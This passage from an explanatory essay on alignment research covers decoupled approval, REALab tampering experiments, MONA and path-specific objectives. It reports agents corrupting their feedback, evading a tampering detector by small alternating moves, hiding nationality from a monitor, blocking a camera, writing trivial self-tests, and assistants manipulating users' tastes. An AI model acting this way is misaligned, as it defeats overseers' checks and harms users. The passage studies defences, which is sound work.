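Here α is the step size, and the gradient in step 4 is the direction in which to move θ to make k more likely. If step 2 drew only one action and used it for both purposes, this would be the ordinary algorithm.

Proposition 7 of the paper states that the expected update is the same as it would be with no corruption at all. The proof takes three lines:

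$$\begin{aligned}
E\big[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]
&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + E\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + E\big[c_{s'}\big]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]
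\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ for $\tilde d$. The second line holds because the algorithm draws a and k independently. The offset depends on a and the gradient depends on k, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. If k were equal to a, the second line would fail, because the offset an action produces would always be multiplied by that action's own gradient.

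Suppose an assistant can act honestly or manipulatively, and the user's true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for the manipulative one. Performing the manipulative action adds 10 to whatever answer the user gives at that step, and the assistant performs it with probability p. Under decoupled approval, queries about the honest action receive 1 + 10p on average and queries about the manipulative action receive 10p, so the honest action leads by 1 for any p. Under ordinary, coupled approval, the honest action receives 1 and the manipulative action receives 10.

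The result concerns the average update, so large offsets still add noise to training. It also doesn't establish which policy training ends with. Uesato and colleagues prove that expected approval never falls, on average, for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies in adjustable proportions, but they do not prove that training a neural network reaches the best policy.

The proof doesn't require the approver to recognize tampering. Rohin Shah, who like the paper's authors worked at DeepMind, discusses this point in the *Alignment Newsletter*. If an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that holds its ratings, the approver only has to see that rewriting a file doesn't help the user, not that it would corrupt the ratings.

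The other version uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Separate draws aren't enough for this version, as Uesato and colleagues show with two actions much like those above. The desired action has a true approval of 1. The corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to any answer received at that step. While the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent often performs it and often asks about it, so inflated answers dominate that action's estimate. When the policy switches to the desired action, the answers stop being inflated, the desired action's estimate falls, and the policy switches back. Although the draws are independent at each step, they are linked over the whole of training because the policy changes.

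The remedy is an importance correction, which makes updates larger for less likely queries. The estimates for all actions then move equally fast on average. Under the additive assumption, the differences between the corrected estimates converge to the differences in true approval. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected version favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and coupled approval did so in none.

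The corrected and uncorrected versions receive the same feedback, and neither has a causal path from the query to the corruption, so a causal diagram of one step would not distinguish them. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one has to analyse the learning algorithm as well as the objective to find out what a system has an incentive to do.

### Apples and movable blocks

They tested both versions in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent can physically disturb its own feedback. *REALab* (2020) presents this as a model of real deployments, in which a system might corrupt its human supervisors or the implementation of its reward function. The agent receives feedback through registers. Each register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number, so pushing or throwing a block changes the number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts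 every later reading.

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

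The comparison included a "non-embedded" agent that received the true rewards directly and a standard agent that received them through registers. A third agent added a tampering detector to the standard agent. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. Its output lowered the agent's reward, and the episode ended if its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 0.5. The remaining agents received approval scores from the network that the non-embedded agent had learned. Each action's score was its predicted long-run value minus the average over all actions, with no explicit penalty for tampering.

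| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
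| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |

The non-embedded agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. The decoupled Q-learning agent's rate was 12%, which Rohin Shah thinks could be noise. The six-point difference is larger than the variation Uesato and colleagues saw between runs, which was under three points, but they trained each agent only twice. They guess that the Q-learning agent tampered more because the importance correction works less well with a neural network.

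Short-sighted training on approval accounted for most of the improvement over the standard agent. Without decoupling, it cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%, and decoupling cut it by another 12 to 14 percentage points. The coupled agents collected apples as intended and tampered only when their route happened to pass a register. An approver that already knew the task also helped them.

An agent can learn to evade a tampering detector, which is the more obvious solution. The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it eventually learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

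In a second task, where the agent gathers good objects and avoids bad ones, the researchers trained the approver with a penalty for tampering. All the approval agents, with or without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent. Decoupling may therefore add little when the approver can recognize tampering. It mattered much more in 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems where the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80% of the approver's return in all of these problems, while the coupled agent did so in 35%.

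Training took roughly 100 million steps, far too many for a person to rate. People would also find it harder to rate an action the system hasn't taken, because they would have to imagine the results. A recommender couldn't use clicks as the approval signal, because a user can only click on something it has shown, so it would have to show one article and ask about another. Designers may turn to learned approvers instead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), for example, scores an action by the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of reward hacking.

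### A user whose ranking changes

In all the REALab tests, the approver was a fixed network. An agent could distort the approver's numbers as they passed through the register, but it couldn't change the approver's preferences between actions, the way it could change a person's.

Some changes to a user do fit the additive assumption. In one of Carroll and colleagues' earlier examples, the changed user rates both being left alone and being influenced 20 points higher than the original user did. If these ratings are approvals, decoupled approval still favors being left alone by the original 5 points. The same holds for an assistant whose user becomes more generous with every rating, as long as the scale has room at the top. If the user starts giving everything the maximum, the worst effect is that some answers become uninformative.

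Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories doesn't fit, because it reverses which action he prefers. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails when there are "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback for queries about those same actions. Persuasion often works like this. A user who acquires a taste for sensational stories rates them higher, and perhaps rates grammar lessons lower.

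To see what happens then, take the honest and manipulative actions again, with the original user still approving them at 1 and 0. This time the manipulative action adds no offset. It produces a changed user who approves the honest action at 0 and the manipulative one at 3. The change lasts for one step, long enough to affect the answer to that step's query. The system performs the manipulative action with probability p, so the changed user answers a fraction p of the queries. The expected approvals are

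$$\text{honest: } (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 0 = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{manipulative: } (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 3 = 3p$$

The two actions earn the same reward when p = 1/4. If the system manipulates one time in ten, the honest action earns 0.9 and the manipulative one 0.3, so training makes manipulation rarer. Fewer answers then come from the changed user, which lowers the reward for manipulation further, and it dies out. If the system manipulates half the time, the honest action earns 0.5 and the manipulative one 1.5, so training makes manipulation more common until the system always manipulates.

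The policy gradient shows the same thing. If one parameter z sets the probability of manipulation, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the expected change in z is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\big[3p-(1-p)\big] = p(1-p)(4p-1)$$

which is negative below 1/4 and positive above it. The proof of Proposition 7 breaks at its second line, since the corruption now depends on k as well as on a.

Coupled approval does worse because the original user rates only the honest action and the changed user rates only the manipulative one. Manipulation therefore gets the higher rating, 3 to 1, however rarely the system performs it. Decoupling is still an improvement for a system that starts out mostly honest.

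The threshold of 1/4 comes from the numbers in the example. The formula is m/(m + m′), where m is the margin by which the original user prefers the honest action and m′ is the margin by which the changed user prefers the manipulative one. A larger m′ lowers the threshold. If the changed user's approval of manipulation had been 99, the threshold would be 1/100.

A longer-lasting change lowers the threshold too. Suppose each manipulative action changes the user for ten steps, and the policy can't tell whether the user has changed. The changed user then answers a fraction $1-(1-p)^{10}$ of the queries, which exceeds 1/4 when p is above about 2.8%. At p = 5%, the changed user gives about 40% of the answers, and the manipulative action earns 1.2 while the honest one earns 0.6. If the change is permanent, one manipulative action is enough, because the changed user answers every later query.

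Rohin Shah raises a related worry about the experiments. Each episode ended with a reset that undid any tampering, but there may be no such reset outside the experiments. A system that learns by trial and error has to try a tampering action before training can leave that action unreinforced. This is acceptable if each such action does little damage, but not if a single one would do too much. Shah adds that a system that reasons about its actions in advance and has no incentive to tamper might never try it.

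Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could still hold when self-aggrandizing actions are possible, as long as the system is sufficiently unlikely to choose them at each step, but they leave the proof to later work. The example supports this suspicion for brief changes and a low starting probability. For lasting changes, "sufficiently unlikely" could be a very demanding condition.

### A baseline that moves with the policy

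*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* classifies decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default policy is the system's own. The delicate state here is the user, and training scores the queried action given the user's state after the performed action.

This reading is accurate for a single update. While the policy stays fixed, the query can't affect the user who answers it, so no preference path runs from the scored action to the score. But the substitution protects the user less than other policy baselines do, because they use a policy the designer has some reason to trust, while the default policy here is the one being trained. Decoupled approval differs from the ordinary objective, which rewards manipulation, only by drawing a second, independent action to produce the delicate state.

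Decoupled approval also breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the policy still being learned. This is harmless under additive corruption, because the offset cancels regardless of which policy produced it, and Uesato and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges. But if changed preferences rank the actions differently, the effect of the corruption doesn't cancel, and the result depends on where training starts.

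Under Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel, a policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher when the channel is held as that policy leaves it. In the example, always being honest is optimal by this rule. Always manipulating is too, because manipulation changes the user into one who gives manipulation an approval of 3 and honesty an approval of 0. The mixture with p = 1/4 is also optimal, but any small departure from it grows.

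A developer might therefore make matters worse by adding decoupled approval to a system that already manipulates. For example, a recommender that learned from clicks might now push sensational stories at 40% of its opportunities. With the numbers above, the honest action earns 0.6 and the manipulative one 1.2, so the new training would entrench the old behaviour. The approval scores would rise throughout and would not reveal the problem.

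One way to avoid this problem is to let a trusted policy choose the performed actions while the system in training supplies only the queries. The proof of Proposition 7 allows this because it requires the two draws to be independent, but not to come from the same policy. If the trusted policy never manipulates, the original user answers every query, and the honest action scores 1 against 0 for the manipulative one, whatever the trained system would have done. Real people served by the trusted policy would give the answers, so the designer also wouldn't have to simulate the user.

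The drawback is that the system would get feedback only in situations that the trusted policy reaches. Uesato and colleagues draw both actions from one policy partly to concentrate feedback on the situations the system encounters. A trusted policy also can't recover users' original preferences if the old recommender has already changed them, so the developer would need answers from users whom that recommender hasn't influenced.

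## Short-term training under long-term approval

Decoupled approval trains a system one step at a time, on approval that already accounts for later consequences. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) does the same, but the overseer giving the approval scores the action the system actually performed. In both methods, the overseer may be a person or another model.

Sebastian Farquhar, who also led the work on path-specific objectives, developed the method with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They released *MONA* in January 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, published it later that year. They designed the method to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would pay off alone. The Hook is an example because it pays off only on day 2.

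The method aims to prevent all hacks except those that fit within one step. In a post also titled *MONA*, three of the researchers argue that this is progress because people can evaluate single actions more easily than long plans, and because a hack within a single action usually does less damage.

### Who supplies the foresight

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximizes the left-hand expression below. MONA favours the one that maximizes the right-hand expression:

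$$r(s,a) + E\big[V(s')\big] \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected total reward from then on. Training estimates V from what happened after similar actions in the past, so a plan that leads to high reward ten steps later gets reinforced even if no one understands why it worked. In MONA, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

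The change is easy to implement. With a policy gradient method, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run the usual update.

For the reading assistant, the immediate reward is the day-1 rating and the overseer supplies a forecast for day 2. Light reading earns 2 and, if the overseer forecasts its second day correctly, gets another 2. The Lesson earns 1 plus the overseer's forecast f, so training favours it over Light reading only if

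$$1 + f > 4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f > 3$$

The later article's true value is 4. An overseer who forecasts 3.5 is wrong but still gets the Lesson taught, while one who forecasts 2.8 gets Light reading, and the user loses a point. Data from thousands of earlier users might show the true value, but it would make no difference unless it reached the overseer.

The Hook's score depends on what the overseer tries to forecast. If the overseer judges day 2 by the user's present taste, the Hook gets 0 + 2 = 2 and loses. If the overseer forecasts how highly the user will rate day 2 when it comes, the Hook gets 0 + 10 = 10 and wins.

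The graphical test does not detect this second case. *MONA*'s main theorem states that the system has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. The assistant therefore has no control incentive on tomorrow's taste, which never affects its score. Training still selects the Hook, because the overseer's prediction of that taste does affect the score. MONA leaves the choice of baseline to the overseer, who must make it every time they judge an action that might change the user.

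### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps. In these two settings, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward.

In the coding task, the model reads a problem, writes ten test cases, and then writes a program. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the program depends mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the program passes. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to show an effect.

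After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents also wrote more varied tests.

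This setting is the most similar of the three to changing a user's taste, because the first step sets the standard for judging the second. The ordinary agent learned to set an easy standard. However, that standard was a test suite rather than a person's preferences, and none of the experiments changed anyone's preferences.

In the second task, the model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. In the synthetic data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. A correct decision scores 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

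In five runs of each, the ordinary agents scored above that limit and the MONA agents scored close to it. Both almost completely avoided the monitor's penalty, so the ordinary agents' summaries must have conveyed nationality indirectly, in a way the monitor missed. To check, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' did not.

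The monitor's penalty may not be why the model learned to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information indirectly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a gridworld with longer episodes. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box delivered. The agent can earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

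The approval here came from a policy that already did the task as intended, and the MONA agent delivered one box without blocking the camera. The agent blocked the camera more often as the researchers lengthened the horizon over which later rewards could reinforce earlier actions. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera. When they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed that behavior, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

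*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, gives exact figures for the neural-network version. The first two rows below come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm the original runs' results but are not a new replication. In the last row, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on 512 examples.

| Training | Approximate steps | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
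|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 1,500 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task also fails at the hack. Heath ran most configurations only once and trained them for a tiny fraction of the original time. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought back the hack. The 99.9% figure shows what MONA can do when the overseer already knows the best way to do the task, but overseers seldom know this for the tasks people want far-sighted systems to do.

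### What the overseer does not foresee

Two theorems in *MONA* describe how much long-term performance the method preserves. If the overseer's approval equals the long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. If the approval instead reflects what would happen if some expert took over after the action, the trained system does at least as well as that expert. It may do better because it picks the best first step before the expert takes over.

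Scoring actions one at a time can rule out a plan that needs several steps to be useful. Suppose the reading assistant's user needs two lessons before a difficult article is worth reading, and one lesson alone doesn't help. Each lesson earns 1 and the article earns 8 on day 3, so the course is worth 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, while three days of Light reading are worth 6. The overseer scores each action by what would follow if an expert took over, and this expert gives Light reading to anyone who hasn't finished the course. A first lesson therefore scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, while Light reading scores 6. The assistant never starts the course, although it does no worse than the expert.

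An overseer who expected the assistant to teach the second lesson next would score the first at 10. The researchers prefer this kind of approval, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be given what the system is likely to do next. It is less restrictive because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised. But the overseer still has to see why the plan is good. The researchers say MONA would probably miss moves like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder.

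The overseer's ignorance also protects the user. If nobody suspects that a sequence of articles creates a craving, the overseer has no reason to approve the first article for that effect, so training doesn't reinforce it for that effect either. Ordinary training would find the sequence by trial and error. MONA gives no credit for strategies the overseer doesn't understand, good or bad, while a path-specific objective gives no credit for effects that pass through the user's taste, whether or not anyone understands them. The path-specific objective would give the two-lesson course its full 10 points, because the benefit comes through knowledge. But its designer must identify taste as the thing to protect and be able to model it. MONA doesn't require either step to protect the user from a sequence whose early steps look pointless, but it doesn't protect the user when each step looks attractive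 for some other reason.

Developers can improve the overseer's foresight. The system could explain its action before the overseer scores it, or the overseer could commission research or open a prediction market. Each method has a drawback. An explanation gives the system another chance to win approval with a misleading argument. A prediction market may lead the overseer to approve an action without knowing why it is valuable. For example, traders who noticed that a loan summary conveyed nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary because of that prediction.

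A compromise is to assign credit back over a fixed number of steps and rely on the overseer's approval for anything later. This recovers some strategies that the overseer can't foresee, but a two-day horizon would be enough to bring back the Hook.

### What a single step can still do

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognized each test case and returned the expected answer. The researchers' penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but that penalty is not part of MONA. Flattery is another example, since a single response can flatter a user and earn a high rating for it.

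The developer decides how much a single step includes. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the system would need to do unacceptable harm. For an assistant, this could be a tight limit. If an hour-long conversation counts as one step, the system can change the user's mind early enough to benefit before the step ends. If each message is a step, the overseer has to make many more judgements, and for each one must predict how a single remark will affect the user weeks later.

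The system also keeps an incentive to influence the overseer, which is most dangerous when the overseer is the user. If the reading assistant's user gives approval only after opening the Hook, the Hook may already have changed the taste they use to judge it. Asking the user to approve a description beforehand avoids this, although a well-written description could still mislead them.

A commenter on the researchers' post asked whether training would just produce actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. One reply recommended showing the overseer each action's immediate result, which would catch silly mistakes such as clicking the wrong link on a restaurant's website. But when the action is a message to a person, the immediate result includes that person's reaction, and an enthusiastic reaction to the Hook could lead the overseer to approve it.

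Removing an incentive from training also does not guarantee good behaviour. Each step towards a harmful result might look best to the overseer. A trained system might also pursue goals that differ from its reward, and the researchers acknowledge that such a system could choose an action now that commits it to a plan later. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them. They intended the method for systems far more capable than people.

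### Models trained on people's reactions

Many chatbots already learn in a way that resembles MONA. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate individual responses, and training makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. Developers often use these judgments to train a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and supplies the reward. When each response counts as one step, training doesn't credit it for what happens later in the conversation. The remaining danger, which MONA shares, is that a response may earn approval through its effect on the person judging it.

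Early evidence came from a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. *MONA* cites it among demonstrations of reward hacking in language models. More recent work looks at how real users rate such influence.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed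 relationships or lifestyle.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A system trained directly on these ratings would therefore be rewarded, on average, for the responses that the researchers considered risky.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more disempowerment potential. Such a model may be safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but the two tests used different material, so they don't show how much safer.

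These results don't establish that the assistant changed anyone's preferences. A user who believes that colleagues are persecuting him may give a thumbs-up to a response that agrees, because it tells him what he already wanted to hear. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They also found that the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. The study does show that immediate approval is a poor safeguard against this sort of influence.

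*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the separate question of whether current models can change people's minds. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health and then discussed it with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards with similarly one-sided information.

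The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The researchers measured behaviour partly by asking participants to commit money. The results varied between subjects and countries. Because the model was following instructions, the experiments show what it can do but not what training on user feedback would lead it to do.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successfully it changed minds. An overseer who approved or rejected messages by looking for such techniques could therefore miss some of the most effective influence. To catch it, they would have to predict the effect on the user, which again requires foresight.

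### Judging with hindsight

If overseers can't predict the effects of an action, developers could show them the effects before asking for a rating. RLHS, a method that Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by showing the overseer a simulated outcome of the system's response. According to *MONA*, the purpose is to reduce flattery. For example, a user who learns that the product a chatbot praised doesn't work has a reason to withdraw their approval.

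With hindsight, the reading assistant's overseer doesn't have to guess the Lesson's value. The overseer sees that the later article is worth 4, so the Lesson beats Light reading by 5 to 4. But the Hook still wins if the user does the judging after their taste has changed. An accurate simulation of the user will also predict the changed taste, so making it more accurate doesn't help unless the designer also decides whose taste to judge the result by.

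The DeepMind researchers tested a related kind of feedback in the loan task. They passed each summary to a second model that no longer learned, let that model decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as approval for the summary, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the second model to decide by nationality. Although the agent had no later steps of its own to coordinate with, it could still influence the model that acted next. A user who reacts to a system's messages is in much the same position as that second model.

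Hindsight would have helped some of the users in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, but it might not have helped others. Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their later ratings would have corrected their earlier ones. Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and they acted on those beliefs. They would probably have approved of the assistant's answers in hindsight too, as long as they still believed the theories.

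## Which effects pass through preferences, and whether they can be measured

Someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory may soon have new preferences as well. To count the effect of the new belief but leave out the effect of the new preferences, a path-specific objective has to separate the two. The reading assistant example made this easy by listing taste and knowledge separately. With real users, a designer must decide which changes count as changes of preference, and then estimate what the system would have scored without them.

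### Six changes in a user

Each row of this table lists something an assistant might change. If the designer protects it, the objective omits the arrow in the second column, and the assistant no longer gains from the later benefits of the behaviour in the third column.

| What changes | Arrow removed | Useful behaviour that loses its reward |
|---|---|---|
| A want, through true information | From a trial report to the wish for a supplement | Telling people that a product doesn't work |
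| A skill | From piano lessons to the ability to follow a fugue | Teaching |
| A habit | From today's practice to tomorrow's routine | Helping someone keep up an exercise plan |
| A passing mood | From one song to the mood in which the user hears the next | Cheering someone up |
| Trust in the service | From good advice to the user's willingness to return | Admitting mistakes in order to be believed later |
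| A friend's tastes | From a suggestion to the friend's interest in a game | Finding two friends a hobby they can share |

Suppose the user likes a daily supplement because they think it works, and the assistant finds a careful trial that shows no benefit. An objective that protects the wish for the supplement gives the supplement the same value whether or not the user has read the trial, so the assistant gains nothing by mentioning it. The designer could instead protect only the user's underlying aim, health, and let beliefs change. But if the score still depends on the user's ratings, the assistant can also gain from false beliefs that raise those ratings.

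A ban on false statements would only partly prevent manipulation. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who works out her tastes from what she has consumed. A provider who controls what she tries can help her discover those tastes or manipulate her beliefs about them, without telling her anything false.

When a person learns a skill, the designer must decide what to hold fixed. A beginner may find a fugue dull but enjoy it after a year of lessons. The objective gives the lessons no credit if the designer freezes the beginner's rating of the fugue, but it does if the designer freezes the rule for how much this person would enjoy the fugue at each level of skill. Nobody can observe how much the person would enjoy it at a level they haven't reached, so the designer would have to estimate this from other people, whose lessons may have changed their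 tastes as well as their skill.

Exercise routines and compulsive phone checking both work through habit, so an objective that ignores effects through habit removes the reward for encouraging either. Habit is also hard to tell apart from a stable taste. Someone may open an app every morning because they opened it yesterday, or because they have always liked what it offers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes this as a long-standing problem in economics, where researchers have to separate the effect of past choices on later ones from lasting differences between people that they can't observe.

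A brief mood can have lasting effects, as when a person signs a year's contract in a burst of enthusiasm, so moods may need protection even though they fade. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) relies on hedonic adaptation, a psychological theory that people's opinions return to a baseline after temporary changes, but that return would not undo the contract.

A designer can also mistake a short-lived reaction for a lasting preference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants used AI models over a month. At the first interaction, they rated relationship-seeking models 11 percentage points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models then fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. If both rates held, the lead would disappear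 after about 30 sessions, but a baseline recorded on the first day would still include it.

Protecting only the user's tastes from influence is not enough, because an assistant could push the user's friend towards a game so that the user will play it too. For a service with millions of users, preventing this would require a model of how tastes spread between people.

### Trust and taste

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes a position on trust. The objective in its recommender experiment, described earlier, excludes effects that pass through users' interests but counts those that pass through their loyalty, because good service is a fair way to win loyalty. This is a moral choice, and the paper lists deciding what is delicate among the method's ethical difficulties. The justification covers only loyalty won through good service, but the objective rewards any increase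 in loyalty, including one that comes from dependence.

Evidence from real users suggests that effects that pass through preferences are hard to separate from those that don't. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI again, even if they had wanted a person. Yet participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

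One could call this earned trust, since people found out what the AI could do, or a change in their taste in company. An objective that ignores influence through taste but counts influence through trust would reward the shift if it were classed as trust and ignore it if it were classed as taste. A survey question about whom people would rather talk to would get the same answers in both cases.

The formal model can't settle such cases. Carroll and colleagues put preferences, beliefs and emotions into one variable, and an objective that protected that whole variable from influence would remove much of what makes an assistant useful. They also point out that influence described by the same model can seem good or bad depending on the story told about it. For example, Bob's ratings of −100 and 100 could stay the same if, instead of videos that convert him to conspiracy theories, the story involved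 a demanding sport that he dreads at first and comes to love.

### One reader with two histories

Suppose the designer has decided that taste is the thing to protect. The objective then needs the score that would result if the system took some action a but the user's taste developed as it would have under the default action ā. Experiments can sometimes supply this. If a affects taste directly, and nothing else that it changes also affects taste, the designer can combine two measurements:

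$$E\big(Y_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big) = \sum_z E\big(Y \mid do(a, z)\big)\,P\big(z \mid do(\bar a)\big)$$

*Y* is the score and *z* is a possible taste. One group of users shows how common each taste is after the default, and another shows how people with each taste respond to *a*. The formula assumes that no hidden variable affects both taste and score, and that researchers can somehow assign tastes in an experiment.

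The formula fails for most tasks with more than one step. An early state, such as whether the user finished an article, usually affects both later taste and later reward. The objective removes the state's route to reward through taste and keeps its direct route. The calculation must therefore use the early state that a would produce for the direct route and the one that ā would produce for the route through taste, but no user can be in both states.

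Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because it has to take different values along different paths. In their medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. Suppose we want AZT's effect on survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

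Their theorem states that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is none and no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* cites this theorem but appears to reverse it, saying that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such node. Its next sentence gives the early robust state as an example of such a node, which explains the problem only under the original theorem. The paper's conclusion that these effects are generally not identifiable beyond one step is therefore unaffected. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) correctly states that, without hidden common causes, the effect is identifiable if no kept route starts with the same arrow as a removed one.

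### What the trial leaves open

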